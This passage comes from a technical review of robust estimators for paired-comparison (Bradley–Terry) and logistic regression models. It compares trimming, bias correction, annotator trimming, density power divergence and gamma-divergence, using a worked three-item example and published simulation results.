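*Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2017) defines an outlier in binary data as any vote that contradicts the true ranking. By that definition, 26 of the 300 clean results in the running example are outliers. The paper's adaptive method fits scores by least squares to votes coded as $+1$ and $-1$, drops the votes that contradict the scores most strongly, and repeats this, gradually dropping more votes. It stops when the number of votes dropped equals the number that contradict the current ranking.

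For 16 versions of one video, with 32 votes on each pair, the method dropped all 716 votes that contradicted its final ranking, or 19% of the 3,840 votes. The remaining votes all agree with that ranking, so a Bradley–Terry fit to them would give infinite scores. Least squares keeps the scores finite, but they still spread out, with the top score rising from 0.79 to 0.91 and the bottom one falling from −0.72 to −0.90.

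The dropped votes may reflect a minority's real preferences, such as those of the 15 out of 32 people who preferred video 3 to video 4. The method even dropped some majorities, including the 21 votes for video 7 over video 10. Xu and colleagues note that, with a large enough sample from a model such as Bradley–Terry, dropping all the minority votes doesn't change the order of the items. This makes their method easier to defend for ranking items than for scoring them.

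### Symmetric trimming

Čížek's remedy, the symmetrically trimmed estimator, chooses which comparisons to drop without using their results. It ranks each comparison by the probability of its less likely result, $\min(p,q)$, and drops those with the lowest values. In a Bradley–Terry model, these are the comparisons with the widest fitted gaps. The estimator drops expected results and upsets from a lopsided pair together, so the pushes in the derivation above cancel. Its margin weight $a(m)$ is 1 for narrow gaps and 0 for wide ones.

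If the method drops 100 comparisons from the running example, it removes the whole A–C pair, which again gives steps of 1.99 with or without the flips. If the analyst sets it to drop only 20, it drops none, because all 100 A–C comparisons tie and the rule keeps ties, so the estimate remains 1.13.

Čížek proves that the estimator converges to the true parameters, but two of the assumptions are awkward for a fixed set of items. First, the quantity that determines the trimming must have a continuous distribution. Features can make the distribution continuous in a reward model, but a league has only finitely many gaps between scores. Second, the true scores must give a better value of the trimmed criterion than any other scores. The 2004 paper checks the corresponding condition only near the true parameters.

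That assumption can fail in the triangle. On the clean data, the correct fit drops A–C and has a log-likelihood of −73.4. A rival fit puts B just above A, which makes B–C the widest gap, so it drops B–C instead. It describes the A–B results badly but keeps the highly predictable A–C results, and its log-likelihood is −79.1. The estimator therefore picks the correct fit, but by a small margin. If the true steps were 1.5 instead of 2, the rival fit would have the higher log-likelihood (−88.4 against −95.0), and the estimator would give the wrong scores even with unlimited data. With 20 flips between A and B, the rival fit also has the higher log-likelihood (−79.1 against −99.4), and the estimator can rate A and B as equal.

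More trimming does not always give more protection. Trimming can remove at most $n-h$ bad observations, but about $h/2$ bad observations can force all the coefficients to zero if they are copies of good observations with the opposite outcome. Čížek equates the two limits to get $h=2n/3$ and a breakdown point of at most one third, but suggests that keeping at least three quarters of the data is more realistic.

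His simulations used samples of 100 observations with two normally distributed covariates and kept 75 observations from each sample. In the contaminated samples, 5% of the observations had shifted covariates and a wrong outcome. The table gives mean squared errors over 500 runs.

| Method | Clean | Moderate shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.26 | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Bianco–Yohai | 0.28 | 0.49 | 1.33 |
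| Bianco–Yohai with covariate weights | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Symmetric trimming | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Symmetric trimming, then reweighting | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Contamination hardly affects symmetric trimming, but the method's error on clean data is almost four times that of maximum likelihood. It still does worse than maximum likelihood under a moderate shift, so on its own it helps only against extreme outliers.

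A separate experiment placed 10% of the observations at a single point and gave them the wrong outcome. The bias from symmetric trimming was small for almost every location of that point, but comparatively large where the two outcomes were about equally likely. The covariates there are not unusual, so the method keeps the false results and drops good observations elsewhere. In a Bradley–Terry model, false results between closely matched competitors are the same kind of error.

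*Robust and efficient adaptive estimation of binary-choice regression models* (2008) uses the data to determine the amount of trimming. According to the paper, the adaptive version loses no efficiency in large samples without contamination and keeps the robustness of the original.

### Correcting the bias

Another remedy keeps one-sided trimming but subtracts its expected effect, as Huber clipping does. Suppose the method drops every result with a fitted probability below 10%. In the running example, this removes all of C's wins over A and nothing else. Without a correction, the step is 2.11 on the corrupted data and 2.13 on the clean data. Both values are close to 2.20. Above that threshold, the method would also drop the upsets between neighbours, and the scores would diverge.

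With the correction, the general formula $a=q\,w_1+p\,w_0$ applies. The favourite's wins have weight $w_1=1$ and the dropped upsets have weight $w_0=0$, so the margin weight of a trimmed pair is $q$. The steps become 1.96 on the corrupted data and 1.99 on the clean data, and the scores no longer diverge. However, A–C comparisons keep only about 2% of their weight, and the efficiency for the A–C gap is 76%, almost the same as if the analyst had discarded the pair.

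Indirect inference is a more general way to remove bias. It fits a convenient but biased criterion to the data, then finds the model parameters that would produce the same biased result. *Misclassification-robust semiparametric estimation of single-index binary-choice models* applies this approach to binary outcomes, with criteria such as least squares. *A note on robust estimation in logistic regression model* (Bednarski, 2016) avoids the bias by trimming on the explanatory variables, which requires some knowledge of their distribution.

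### Reweighting after trimming

Trimming discards good data, so many methods use the trimmed fit only as a starting point. *Robust and sparse estimation methods for high dimensional linear and logistic regression* (2017) adds a reweighting step for this reason. *Robust Identification of Target Genes and Outliers in Triple-negative Breast Cancer Data* (2018) describes the usual rule, which gives an observation a weight of 1 if its standardized residual is below a cutoff and 0 otherwise.

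This rule can make the estimates worse when outcomes are binary. The trimmed fit to the corrupted data has a step of 1.95, which gives a win by B over A a Pearson residual of 2.65. A cutoff of 2.5, common in linear regression, would drop all 46 recorded upsets and make the scores infinite.

Čížek's reweighting avoids this because the weights don't depend on the outcome. Each comparison gets the weight $\min(0.1,p,q)$, computed from the symmetrically trimmed fit. Comparisons with margins up to 2.2 all get the same weight, and a comparison with a margin of 4 gets 18% of that weight. In the running example, reweighting raises the efficiency for the A–C gap from 75% to 83%. But the false results regain some influence, and the step on the corrupted data falls from 1.99 to 1.70.

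### Trimming pairs or annotators

Trimming can also treat all the results between two items as one observation, as in Vandev and Neykov's breakdown theorem. A total such as 78 wins in 100 can be improbably high or low, so the method no longer removes upsets selectively.

In a triangle, the model can fit any two pairs perfectly, so the method drops the pair whose win rate is closest to one half, because that pair's win total has the lowest probability even under a perfect fit. It drops A–C from the corrupted data and recovers steps of 1.99. If the 20 flips are between A and B instead, it drops A–B and infers a margin of 1.90 from the other two pairs. Both results are good partly because the flips happened to move the affected pair's win rate towards one half. The method could just as easily drop an uncorrupted pair of evenly matched competitors. In a larger comparison graph, the choice depends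 more on misfit.

Removing 20 false records this way also removes 80 correct ones. Vandev and Neykov themselves object that group trimming can leave many regular observations unused. Their theorem also requires leaving out pairs in which one item won every time, which discards some of the clearest evidence about the scores.

The number of groups trimmed can change the conclusion. Neykov and Müller analysed a toxicology experiment with 48 groups, after removing two that had no responses. Maximum likelihood on all the data gave a coefficient of −11.4 for the logarithm of the concentration. Deleting the two groups that earlier analysts had suspected changed it to −15.5. Trimmed likelihood dropped those two and eight more, which moved the coefficient in the opposite direction, to −9.3.

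Trimming whole annotators often works better than trimming individual judgments. Suppose each annotator judges 50 comparisons, each with a margin of 2. A careful annotator's judgments have an expected log-likelihood of −18, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The expected value for an annotator who chooses at random is −56, about eight of those standard deviations lower, which separates the two annotators more clearly than any single judgment could.

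Trimming annotators also causes much less bias than trimming single judgments. If all annotators are careful, dropping the worst-fitting 5% of them raises the fitted margin from 2 to about 2.05, while dropping the worst-fitting 5% of single judgments raises it to 2.54. Annotator trimming can also be used on language-model preference data that record who made each judgment. But it needs enough judgments from each person. With five comparisons each, the difference between a careful annotator and a random one shrinks to 2.6 standard deviations.

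## Density power divergence

The density power divergence gives each result a weight that falls smoothly as the result's fitted probability falls. The analyst chooses a single constant, $\alpha$, which sets how fast the weight falls. The objective also includes a correction that keeps the scores unbiased on clean data. The method therefore avoids two problems with trimming, which requires the analyst to choose in advance how many results to drop and inflates the scores on clean data by dropping genuine upsets.

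### From a divergence to a loss

A divergence measures how far a model's distribution $f$ is from the distribution $h$ that produced the data. In *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*, Basu, Harris and colleagues (1998) proposed a family of divergences that reads, for outcomes $y$ that one can list,

$$d_\alpha(h,f)=\sum_y\Big\{f(y)^{1+\alpha}-\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)h(y)f(y)^\alpha+\frac1\alpha h(y)^{1+\alpha}\Big\},\qquad \alpha>0.$$

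The divergence is zero when $f=h$ and positive otherwise. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum h\log(h/f)$, and minimizing it gives the maximum likelihood estimator. At $\alpha=1$ the three terms combine into $\sum(f-h)^2$, so the estimator is least squares on probabilities. Values in between trade precision for robustness. Jones, Hjort and colleagues (2000), in *A comparison of related density-based minimum divergence estimators*, found that a rival method of the gamma-divergence type performs quite similarly overall.

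To turn the divergence into a loss for one comparison, drop the last term, which doesn't involve the scores, and replace the unknown $h$ in the middle term with the recorded result. Let $u=\sigma(m)$ be the model's probability of that result, where $m$ is the signed margin. The loss is

$$\rho_\alpha(u)=u^{1+\alpha}+(1-u)^{1+\alpha}-\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)u^\alpha .$$

Adding the constant $1/\alpha$ and letting $\alpha$ go to zero gives $-\log u$, the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For positive $\alpha$ the loss is bounded. The loss for an upset with model probability 0 is only $1+1/\alpha$ higher than the loss for a result with model probability 1, a difference of 3 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 2 for $\alpha=1$.

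The last term alone looks like a sufficient robust loss, since it rewards the model for giving the recorded results high probability. But it is not Fisher consistent. If A beats B in a share $r$ of comparisons, the margin that maximizes $r\,p^\alpha+(1-r)(1-p)^\alpha$ is

$$m=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\frac{r}{1-r}\qquad(\alpha<1).$$

With $r=0.88$ the true margin is 1.99. Without the first two terms, the minimum would be at twice that, 3.98, for $\alpha=0.5$, and would go to infinity as $\alpha$ approaches 1. These terms do not depend on who wins, and their sum rises from $2^{-\alpha}$ for an even match to 1 for an infinite margin. They therefore penalize large margins, by exactly the amount needed to bring the minimum back to 1.99.

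Ghosh and Basu (2014) note in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* that, in linear regression with normal errors, the corresponding term doesn't depend on the regression coefficients and can be left out. The term must be kept when the data are wins and losses. Kalogridis, Claeskens and Van Aelst (2023), in *Robust and efficient estimation of nonparametric generalized linear models*, consider this built-in consistency a practical advantage over methods that need a separate correction for each model.

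### How hard an upset pulls

The slope of $u$ with respect to the margin is $u(1-u)$. Differentiating the loss and collecting terms gives the pull of a result on the margin:

$$-\frac{d\rho_\alpha}{dm}=(1+\alpha)\,(1-u)\,\big[u^\alpha(1-u)+u(1-u)^\alpha\big].$$

The factor $1-u$ is the pull under maximum likelihood. The bracket keeps its value when $u$ and $1-u$ change places, so it is the same for both possible results. It is the margin weight,

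$$a(m)=p^\alpha q+p\,q^\alpha,$$

where $p$ and $q=1-p$ are the two items' win probabilities. The constant $1+\alpha$ multiplies every comparison equally and has no effect on the scores.

| Signed margin | Pull, $\alpha=0$ | Pull, $\alpha=0.5$ | Pull, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.078 | 0.0098 |

The pull peaks at a signed margin of about −1 for $\alpha=0.5$ and at −0.69 for $\alpha=1$. As the margin becomes more negative beyond the peak, the pull falls to zero, roughly like $e^{-\alpha|m|}$ for $\alpha$ up to 1, so the estimator is redescending for every positive $\alpha$.

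At $\alpha=0.5$ the method is nearly a smooth version of Huber clipping. Relative to an even match, its weights at margins of 1, 2, 4 and 6 are 0.86, 0.59, 0.21 and 0.07, each within 0.04 of the weight from clipping at 1.345. The two methods have different derivations but give almost the same scores, as one might expect when they can differ only in the margin weight.

The usual rule that a larger $\alpha$ gives more robustness also has a limit here. At $\alpha=2$ the margin weight is $p^2q+pq^2=pq$, half its value of $2pq$ at $\alpha=1$, so the scores at the two settings differ only by a factor of 2. Above 2, the method discounts lopsided pairs less than it does at $\alpha=1$.

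### The Brier score and the running example

At $\alpha=1$ the loss simplifies to

$$\rho_1(u)=2(1-u)^2-1.$$

Apart from the constants, this is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. For a pair that met $n$ times, with a recorded win rate $r$ and a fitted one $p$, the squared errors add up to $n(p-r)^2$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the fitted scores. The method therefore fits the scores by making the ordinary squared distance between predicted and recorded win rates small. Maximum likelihood divides these squared distances by approximately $pq$, so a given gap counts for much more in a lopsided pair.

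Yamasaki uses this loss for Bradley–Terry scores but counts each pair once, however often its members met. The loss has a practical advantage in Yamasaki's model, which estimates the win-probability curve from the data. The curve can reach exactly zero, which can make the log-likelihood of a new result impossible to compute, while the squared error is always finite.

In the corrupted running example, the step $s$ minimizes

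$$2\,\big(\sigma(s)-0.88\big)^2+\big(\sigma(2s)-0.78\big)^2,$$

and the solution is 1.59, compared with 1.13 for maximum likelihood. The fitted model now predicts 83 wins for A over B, where the records show 88, and 96 over C, where they show 78. Most of the misfit has moved to the pair with the errors.

The next table gives the estimated A–B margin for the same sets of flips as before.

| Flipped results | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
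|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 20 of A's wins over C | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| 10 of the stronger item's wins in every pair | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 20 of A's wins over B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

As with Huber clipping, the estimate improves only when the false records are in the lopsided pair, and it gets slightly worse when they are between A and B.

### Influence and variance

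Ghosh and Basu derived the large-sample theory for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. They treat the covariates as fixed and let each outcome have its own distribution, which suits paired comparisons because the schedule fixes who meets whom and only the winner is random. Their theory applies to a Bradley–Terry model with a fixed set of items, provided that their regularity conditions hold, one item's score serves as the reference, and the comparison graph is connected.

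Two matrices describe the estimator:

$$J=\sum_k a_k\,p_kq_k\,x_kx_k^\top,\qquad K=\sum_k a_k^2\,p_kq_k\,x_kx_k^\top .$$

Adding one comparison with covariate vector $x$ and outcome $y$ shifts the scores by about $a(m)(y-p)\,J^{+}x$, and the scores have approximate covariance matrix $J^{+}KJ^{+}$. When $\alpha=0$, every weight is 1, $J$ and $K$ both equal the information matrix $H$, and the formulas reduce to those for maximum likelihood.

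In the running example at the true scores, moving from maximum likelihood to $\alpha=1$ reduces the effect of one A–C flip on the A–B gap from 0.071 to 0.015, but increases the effect of one A–B flip from 0.083 to 0.093.

The variance formula also shows an error in the efficiencies that Ghosh and Basu tabulate for logistic regression. When all coefficients are close to zero, every comparison is nearly even and gets the same weight, $2^{-\alpha}$. A common weight cancels from $J^{+}KJ^{+}$, so the efficiency should be practically 100% for any $\alpha$. Their table gives 70.7% for $\alpha=0.5$ and 50.0% for $\alpha=1$. These figures equal $2^{-\alpha}$, the result of using the inverse of $J$ alone as the variance. The table therefore greatly understates the method's efficiency when comparisons are nearly even.

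Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*, derive the same estimating equation with random covariates. In a league with a fixed schedule, maximum likelihood already bounds the influence of a flipped result, so the benefit of a positive $\alpha$ is that it reduces that influence.

With random covariates, as in a reward based on features, a positive $\alpha$ bounds an outlier's influence only if the outlier also has a large margin, although they conclude that it does so for every kind of outlier. In the earlier example with a single feature, an upset's contribution to the estimating equation under maximum likelihood grows with the losing response's advantage. With $\alpha=1$, it falls from 0.57 at an advantage of 1 to 0.002 at 10. But a comparison with a margin of zero keeps its full weight no matter how extreme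 its features are, so bounding its influence still requires a separate weight on the covariates.

### Tests on logistic regression data

Ghosh and Basu refitted two small medical data sets that contain known influential observations. The first records whether each of 33 leukemia patients survived for at least 52 weeks, and it includes one patient who survived despite a white blood cell count of 100,000. The second is the familiar set of 39 breathing measurements with its two dominant observations. The table gives one coefficient from each data set, with its standard error in parentheses.

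| Fit | Leukemia: white cell count | Breathing: log volume |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −0.32 (0.19) | 5.18 (1.86) |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | −0.34 (0.20) | 5.46 (2.12) |
| $\alpha=0.3$ | −2.00 (1.39) | 30.57 (21.68) |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | −2.02 (1.70) | 34.13 (30.54) |
| Maximum likelihood without the influential observations | −2.36 (1.36) | 39.55 (23.25) |

Between $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.3$ the estimates jump from one solution to another. Such jumps are possible because the weights depend on the fit. As the coefficient for the white cell count becomes more negative, the long survivor's survival becomes less probable under the model and the observation receives less weight, which lets the coefficient fall further. At $\alpha=0.5$ the fitted log-odds of that patient's survival are below −17, and the observation has practically no effect.

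Whether the jump is an improvement depends on whether the influential observations are errors. Without the two dominant observations in the breathing data, only one observation keeps the two outcomes from separating, so the slopes of around 30 have standard errors nearly as large. The Künsch–Stefanski–Carroll estimator kept the slopes near 5 on the same data. In a league, a method that treats a favourite's only two losses as errors would similarly raise the favourite's score.

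The effect was milder in a third example, an experiment on insect damage to carrots in which one count was out of line. The coefficient for one block of the field fell from 0.54 under maximum likelihood to 0.50 with $\alpha=0.5$, and its p-value rose from 0.028 to 0.055. Its standard error also grew, from 0.232 to 0.246, so part of the lost significance reflects lower precision rather than removing the bad count's effect.

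Basu, Ghosh and colleagues built tests on the estimator by comparing its distance from a hypothesized value with its estimated variance, as the standard Wald test does for maximum likelihood. In the leukemia data, removing the long survivor raises the standard test's p-value for the hypothesis that neither covariate has an effect from 0.023 to 0.068, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They then simulated samples of 20 to 100 observations with two normally distributed covariates and true coefficients 0, 1 and 1, repeating each setting 1,000 times. To contaminate a sample, they added 3% of observations with both covariates near 5 and the wrong outcome.

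On the contaminated samples, the tests with $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$ no longer held their nominal 5% false rejection rate and lost much of their power, while those with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$ stayed stable. On clean samples, the latter two had less power at small sample sizes, but the difference had nearly vanished by 60 observations.

Setting $\alpha=0.1$ was not enough because the margin weight still left the planted errors too much influence. These errors have a margin of 10, where an observation keeps 39% of the weight of an even match with $\alpha=0.1$ but less than 1% with $\alpha=0.5$. A genuine upset at that margin has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a method that discounts every upset there discounts almost no genuine results. The simulation doesn't test errors at margins of 1 or 2.

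### Graded comparisons

Kurata and Hamada (2018), in *A discrete probabilistic model for analyzing pairwise comparison matrices*, applied the divergence to paired comparisons directly, though not to wins and losses. Their data come from the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method in which people state how many times more important one criterion is than another. The answers come from a short list of ratios, for example

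$$\tfrac18,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac12,\ 1,\ 2,\ 4,\ 8.$$

Each criterion $i$ has a priority $\pi_i$, whose logarithm plays the part of a score. In the version of the model that fitted best, the probability of answer $c$ is proportional to

$$\exp\{-(\log c-\log(\pi_i/\pi_j))^2\}.$$

The divergence has the same form as before, with a sum over all the possible answers in place of the two terms $u^{1+\alpha}+(1-u)^{1+\alpha}$.

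They first refitted a published set of 28 judgements about eight criteria for choosing a house, labelled *a* to *h*. In one judgement, *c* is six times as important as *g*. In two others, *a* is three times as important as *c* and *g* is three times as important as *a*, which implies that *g* is nine times as important as *c*. With the priority of *a* fixed at 1, maximum likelihood gives *c* a priority of 0.84 and *g* a priority of 0.95. With $\alpha=0.5$ these become 0.55 and 1.50, so *g* overtakes *a* and the fit moves away from the judgement that conflicts with the other two. The priority of *b* stays at 0.33. Nobody knows the true priorities, so the example shows how the method works but not that it is more accurate.

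The true priorities are known in their simulations, where ten respondents compared five items on the seven-point scale above. Kurata and Hamada summed the absolute errors in the four free priorities and averaged the total over 200 repetitions.

| Contamination | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.410 | 0.448 | 0.521 |
| Random answers with probability 20% | 0.711 | 0.591 | 0.579 | 0.668 |
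| Two respondents use only ⅛ and 8 | 0.823 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.869 |
| Five respondents have one judgement inverted, forming a cycle | 0.757 | 0.628 | 0.553 | 0.591 |
| All ten have one judgement inverted, forming a cycle | 1.285 | 1.139 | 0.835 | 0.793 |

A moderate $\alpha$ reduces the error in every contaminated case, but with two respondents who use only the extreme answers, $\alpha=0.5$ does worse than maximum likelihood. Kurata and Hamada recommend values from 0.2 to 0.4 for this kind of data. When they tried a single respondent, which gives just ten judgements, their model did worse than simple averaging methods even without contamination.

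These gains don't carry over to win–loss records because, at the same priority ratio, a graded answer can be far less probable than a loss by the stronger item. Suppose that one item's priority is four times another's. On the seven-point scale, the model gives the correct answer, 4, a probability of 42%, and the inverted answer, ¼, a probability of 0.02%. With $\alpha=0.5$, the inverted answer gets about 2% of the weight of the correct one. In a Bradley–Terry model with the same ratio, the weaker item wins 20% of the time, and the residual from its win gets exactly the same weight as the residual from a win by the stronger item.

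## Gamma-divergence and heavy contamination

The probabilities in a model distribution $f$ add up to one. If 10% of the data are contaminated, the clean part adds up to only 0.9, so even the true $f$ doesn't match it. With the density power divergence, this mismatch biases the estimate slightly when contamination is light and badly when it is heavy. The gamma-divergence avoids the problem by comparing only the shapes of the two distributions.

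For a data distribution $g$ and a model distribution $f$, the divergence is

$$D_\gamma(g,f)=\frac{1}{\gamma(1+\gamma)}\Big\{\|g\|-\sum_y g(y)\Big(\frac{f(y)}{\|f\|}\Big)^{\gamma}\Big\},\qquad \|f\|=\Big(\sum_y f(y)^{1+\gamma}\Big)^{\frac1{1+\gamma}}.$$

Because of the division by $\|f\|$, rescaling $f$ has no effect. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the estimator becomes maximum likelihood. Jones and colleagues found that the estimator is equivalent to one Windham proposed in 1995 from a different starting point. *Minimum Gamma Divergence for Regression and Classification Problems* (Eguchi, 2024) derives the gamma-divergence from the density power divergence by comparing $g$ with $\kappa f$ instead of $f$ and choosing the best $\kappa$.

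### Why a large share of bad data can drop out

Suppose that a share $c$ of the data comes from the true distribution $f^*$ and the rest from some other distribution $h$, so that $g=cf^*+(1-c)h$. Only the last term of the divergence depends on $f$, and minimizing the divergence means maximizing the sum in that term. The sum splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y g\Big(\frac{f}{\|f\|}\Big)^{\gamma}=c\sum_y f^*\Big(\frac{f}{\|f\|}\Big)^{\gamma}+(1-c)\sum_y h\Big(\frac{f}{\|f\|}\Big)^{\gamma}.$$

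The clean part is largest at $f=f^*$, and multiplying it by $c$ lowers the peak without moving it. If the model gives the contaminating outcomes almost no probability when $f$ is near $f^*$, the second part is close to zero there, and the estimate stays close to the truth even when the contaminated share $1-c$ is large. This is the central result of Fujisawa and Eguchi (2008), *Robust parameter estimation with a small bias against heavy contamination*. Ren, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Robust high-dimensional regression for data with anomalous responses*, state the condition for a clean share above one half.

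Under the density power divergence, $c$ multiplies only one of the two terms that depend on $f$, so it moves the minimum. Take normal data with a known mean of 0 and an unknown standard deviation whose true value is 1, and let 40% of the observations be outliers so distant that the model gives them practically no probability. With unlimited data, $\alpha=1$ and $c=0.6$, the density power estimate of the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2c^{2/3}-1}=1.54$, while the gamma-divergence estimate is 1. Fujisawa's *Normalized estimating equation for robust parameter estimation* concludes, for a wider class, that the bias can be close to zero under heavy contamination if the estimating equation is normalized in this way, but not otherwise.

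### The estimator for comparisons

Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, applied the divergence to logistic regression. With two outcomes the normalized probability simplifies, and the method maximizes the sum over comparisons of

$$\sigma\big((1+\gamma)m\big)^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)},$$

where $m$ is the signed margin. Setting the derivative to zero gives

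$$\sum_k w_k\big\{y_k-\sigma\big((1+\gamma)x_k^\top s\big)\big\}x_k=0,\qquad w_k=\sigma\big((1+\gamma)m_k\big)^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}.$$

The equation needs no separate correction term, because the enlarged margin inside the braces does that job.

Hung and colleagues conclude that their method has a further advantage because it down-weights only mismatched labels. Its weight $w_k$ is small only when the recorded result contradicts the fitted scores. John Copas's 1988 method, which fits a model with a constant flip rate, also discounts correct results in lopsided comparisons, because its weights fall with the size of the margin.

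That conclusion overlooks the change in the residual. Write $S=p^{1+\gamma}+q^{1+\gamma}$, so that $\sigma((1+\gamma)m)=p^{1+\gamma}/S$ when the first-named item wins. Its win then contributes

$$\frac{p^\gamma}{S^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}}\cdot\frac{q^{1+\gamma}}{S}=a(m)\,q,\qquad a(m)=\frac{(pq)^\gamma}{(p^{1+\gamma}+q^{1+\gamma})^{(2\gamma+1)/(1+\gamma)}},$$

and the same steps show that its loss contributes $-a(m)\,p$. The method thus multiplies both possible results of a pair by the same factor, as every Fisher-consistent estimator of this kind must. At $\gamma=1$ and a margin of 2, an expected result has $w=0.99$ and an upset has $w=0.13$. But the enlarged margin cuts the residual of the expected result from 0.119 to 0.018, and the contributions of both results end up at 15% of their maximum-likelihood values.

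The next table gives the margin weights relative to an even match.

| Margin | $\alpha=1$ | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.17 | 0.026 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |

For large margins, the weight falls like $e^{-\gamma|m|}$, however large $\gamma$ is. The density power weight never falls faster than about $e^{-|m|}$, so a large $\gamma$ makes the weight fall much faster than any $\alpha$ can. The two families also overlap. Hayashi and Eguchi (2025), in *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation*, found that $\gamma=-2$ gives the Brier score, which is the density power loss at $\alpha=1$. The formula for $a(m)$ confirms this, since $a(m)$ reduces to $pq$ at $\gamma=-2$.

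### The running example

With 20 of A's wins over C reversed, the fitted step at $\gamma=1$ is 1.73. The table shows the estimated A–B margin for each earlier set of flips. The true margin is 2.

| Flipped results | Maximum likelihood | $\alpha=1$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 20 of A's wins over C | 1.13 | 1.59 | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| 10 of the stronger item's wins in every pair | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
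| 20 of A's wins over B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

As $\gamma$ grows, the estimates approach those from discarding the A–C comparisons altogether, which are 1.99, 1.99, 1.27 and 0.75.

The two divergences differ more clearly under heavy contamination. Suppose the records reverse 60 of A's 98 wins over C, so that C appears to win most of their comparisons. Maximum likelihood then gives a step of 0.36, the density power divergence at $\alpha=1$ gives 0.41, and the gamma-divergence gives 0.61 at $\gamma=1$ and 1.88 at $\gamma=2$. At $\gamma=2$ the false majority has almost no effect on the estimate, because the results involving B keep the A–C margin near 4, where the model gives C's wins very little probability.

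### Where the argument fails

The argument requires wrong results to have little probability near the true scores. At $\gamma=1$, an upset at score margin $m$ contributes $\sigma(-2|m|)^{1/2}$ to the criterion. This is 0.018 at a margin of 4, but 0.13 at 2, 0.35 at 1 and 0.71 for an even match, where a correct result contributes the same amount. Wrong results between close rivals therefore don't drop out of the criterion at any contamination rate.

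Large margins are not enough either. Suppose A and C play only each other, their true margin is 4, and 10% of the results flip at random. Hung and colleagues show that such flips amount to a mixture, here of 80% clean results and 20% coin tosses. As Eguchi notes, without covariates the estimated probabilities equal the observed frequencies whatever $\gamma$ is, so the fitted margin is 2.05, the same as under maximum likelihood. At the true margin, C's wins have a probability below 2% under the model, so the condition seems to hold. But the clean part of the criterion is almost flat there. At $\gamma=1$, reducing the margin from 4 to 2.05 lowers the clean part by 0.005 and raises the coin-toss part by 0.010. The argument works only if other comparisons keep the fitted margin from shrinking.

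This single pair contradicts a claim by Hung and colleagues. They state that if flips are equally likely in both directions, at a rate that may vary with the covariates in any way, a large $\gamma$ gives a consistent estimate. They argue that the contaminating part of the criterion tends to a constant as $\gamma$ grows. But the clean part flattens too. Eguchi shows that for large $\gamma$ the loss approaches the 0–1 loss, which for comparisons is the number of upsets. That number depends on the order of the items but not on the gaps between them.

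If every flip rate is below one half, the direction of the scores can still be recovered, but their scale cannot. The stronger item still wins most of the recorded comparisons in each pair, so with unlimited data the true order gives the fewest upsets. For a reward that is linear in its features, knowing the likelier winner of every possible comparison fixes the coefficients up to a common factor. In the running example, with random flips of 10% in every pair and unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives a step of 1.21 and $\gamma=1$ gives 1.34. For large $\gamma$, the step approaches 1.42, the apparent margin between neighbours.

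Even the order is reliable only for items that are compared directly with each other. In the earlier example where random flips placed B above A, the comparison graph is a tree, so every $\gamma$ gives the same wrong order.

Copas's method can recover the scale because it includes the flips in the model. For the lone pair, correcting for a known flip rate of 10% changes the apparent margin of 2.05 back to 4. But someone must supply the flip rate, because it cannot be estimated from the results of a single pair.

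### Simulations with mislabeled outcomes

Hung and colleagues took their covariates from a medical data set on diabetes among Pima women. In each of 500 replicates they drew 500 covariate vectors, generated outcomes from a logistic model and flipped some of them under one of four schemes:

- constant flip rates, different for the two outcomes
- a common rate that rises with the probability of a positive outcome
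- rates that follow random combinations of the covariates
- rates that are high only in certain regions of the covariates.

The flip rates started at 5% and rose to as much as 50% for some observations. The score was the share of correct predictions on fresh, correctly labeled data.

Copas's method did best with few flips, and the gamma-divergence came close, but the gamma-divergence did best under all four schemes when there were many. It also beat the density power divergence, even though Hung and colleagues used clean data to help choose $\alpha$ but not $\gamma$. A fourth robust method, which assumes errors cluster near the decision boundary, sometimes did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

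Two features of the design favour the gamma-divergence. First, each of the nine coefficients came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, which gives the margins a standard deviation of about 6, so most flips strongly contradicted the model. Second, the share of correct predictions depends only on the direction of the coefficients, so it does not penalise a method that fails to recover their scale. The gamma-divergence may have beaten the density power divergence simply because it discounts contradictory outcomes more steeply. The average selected $\gamma$ was between 1.3 and 2.5, and no $\alpha$ gives a comparable weight.

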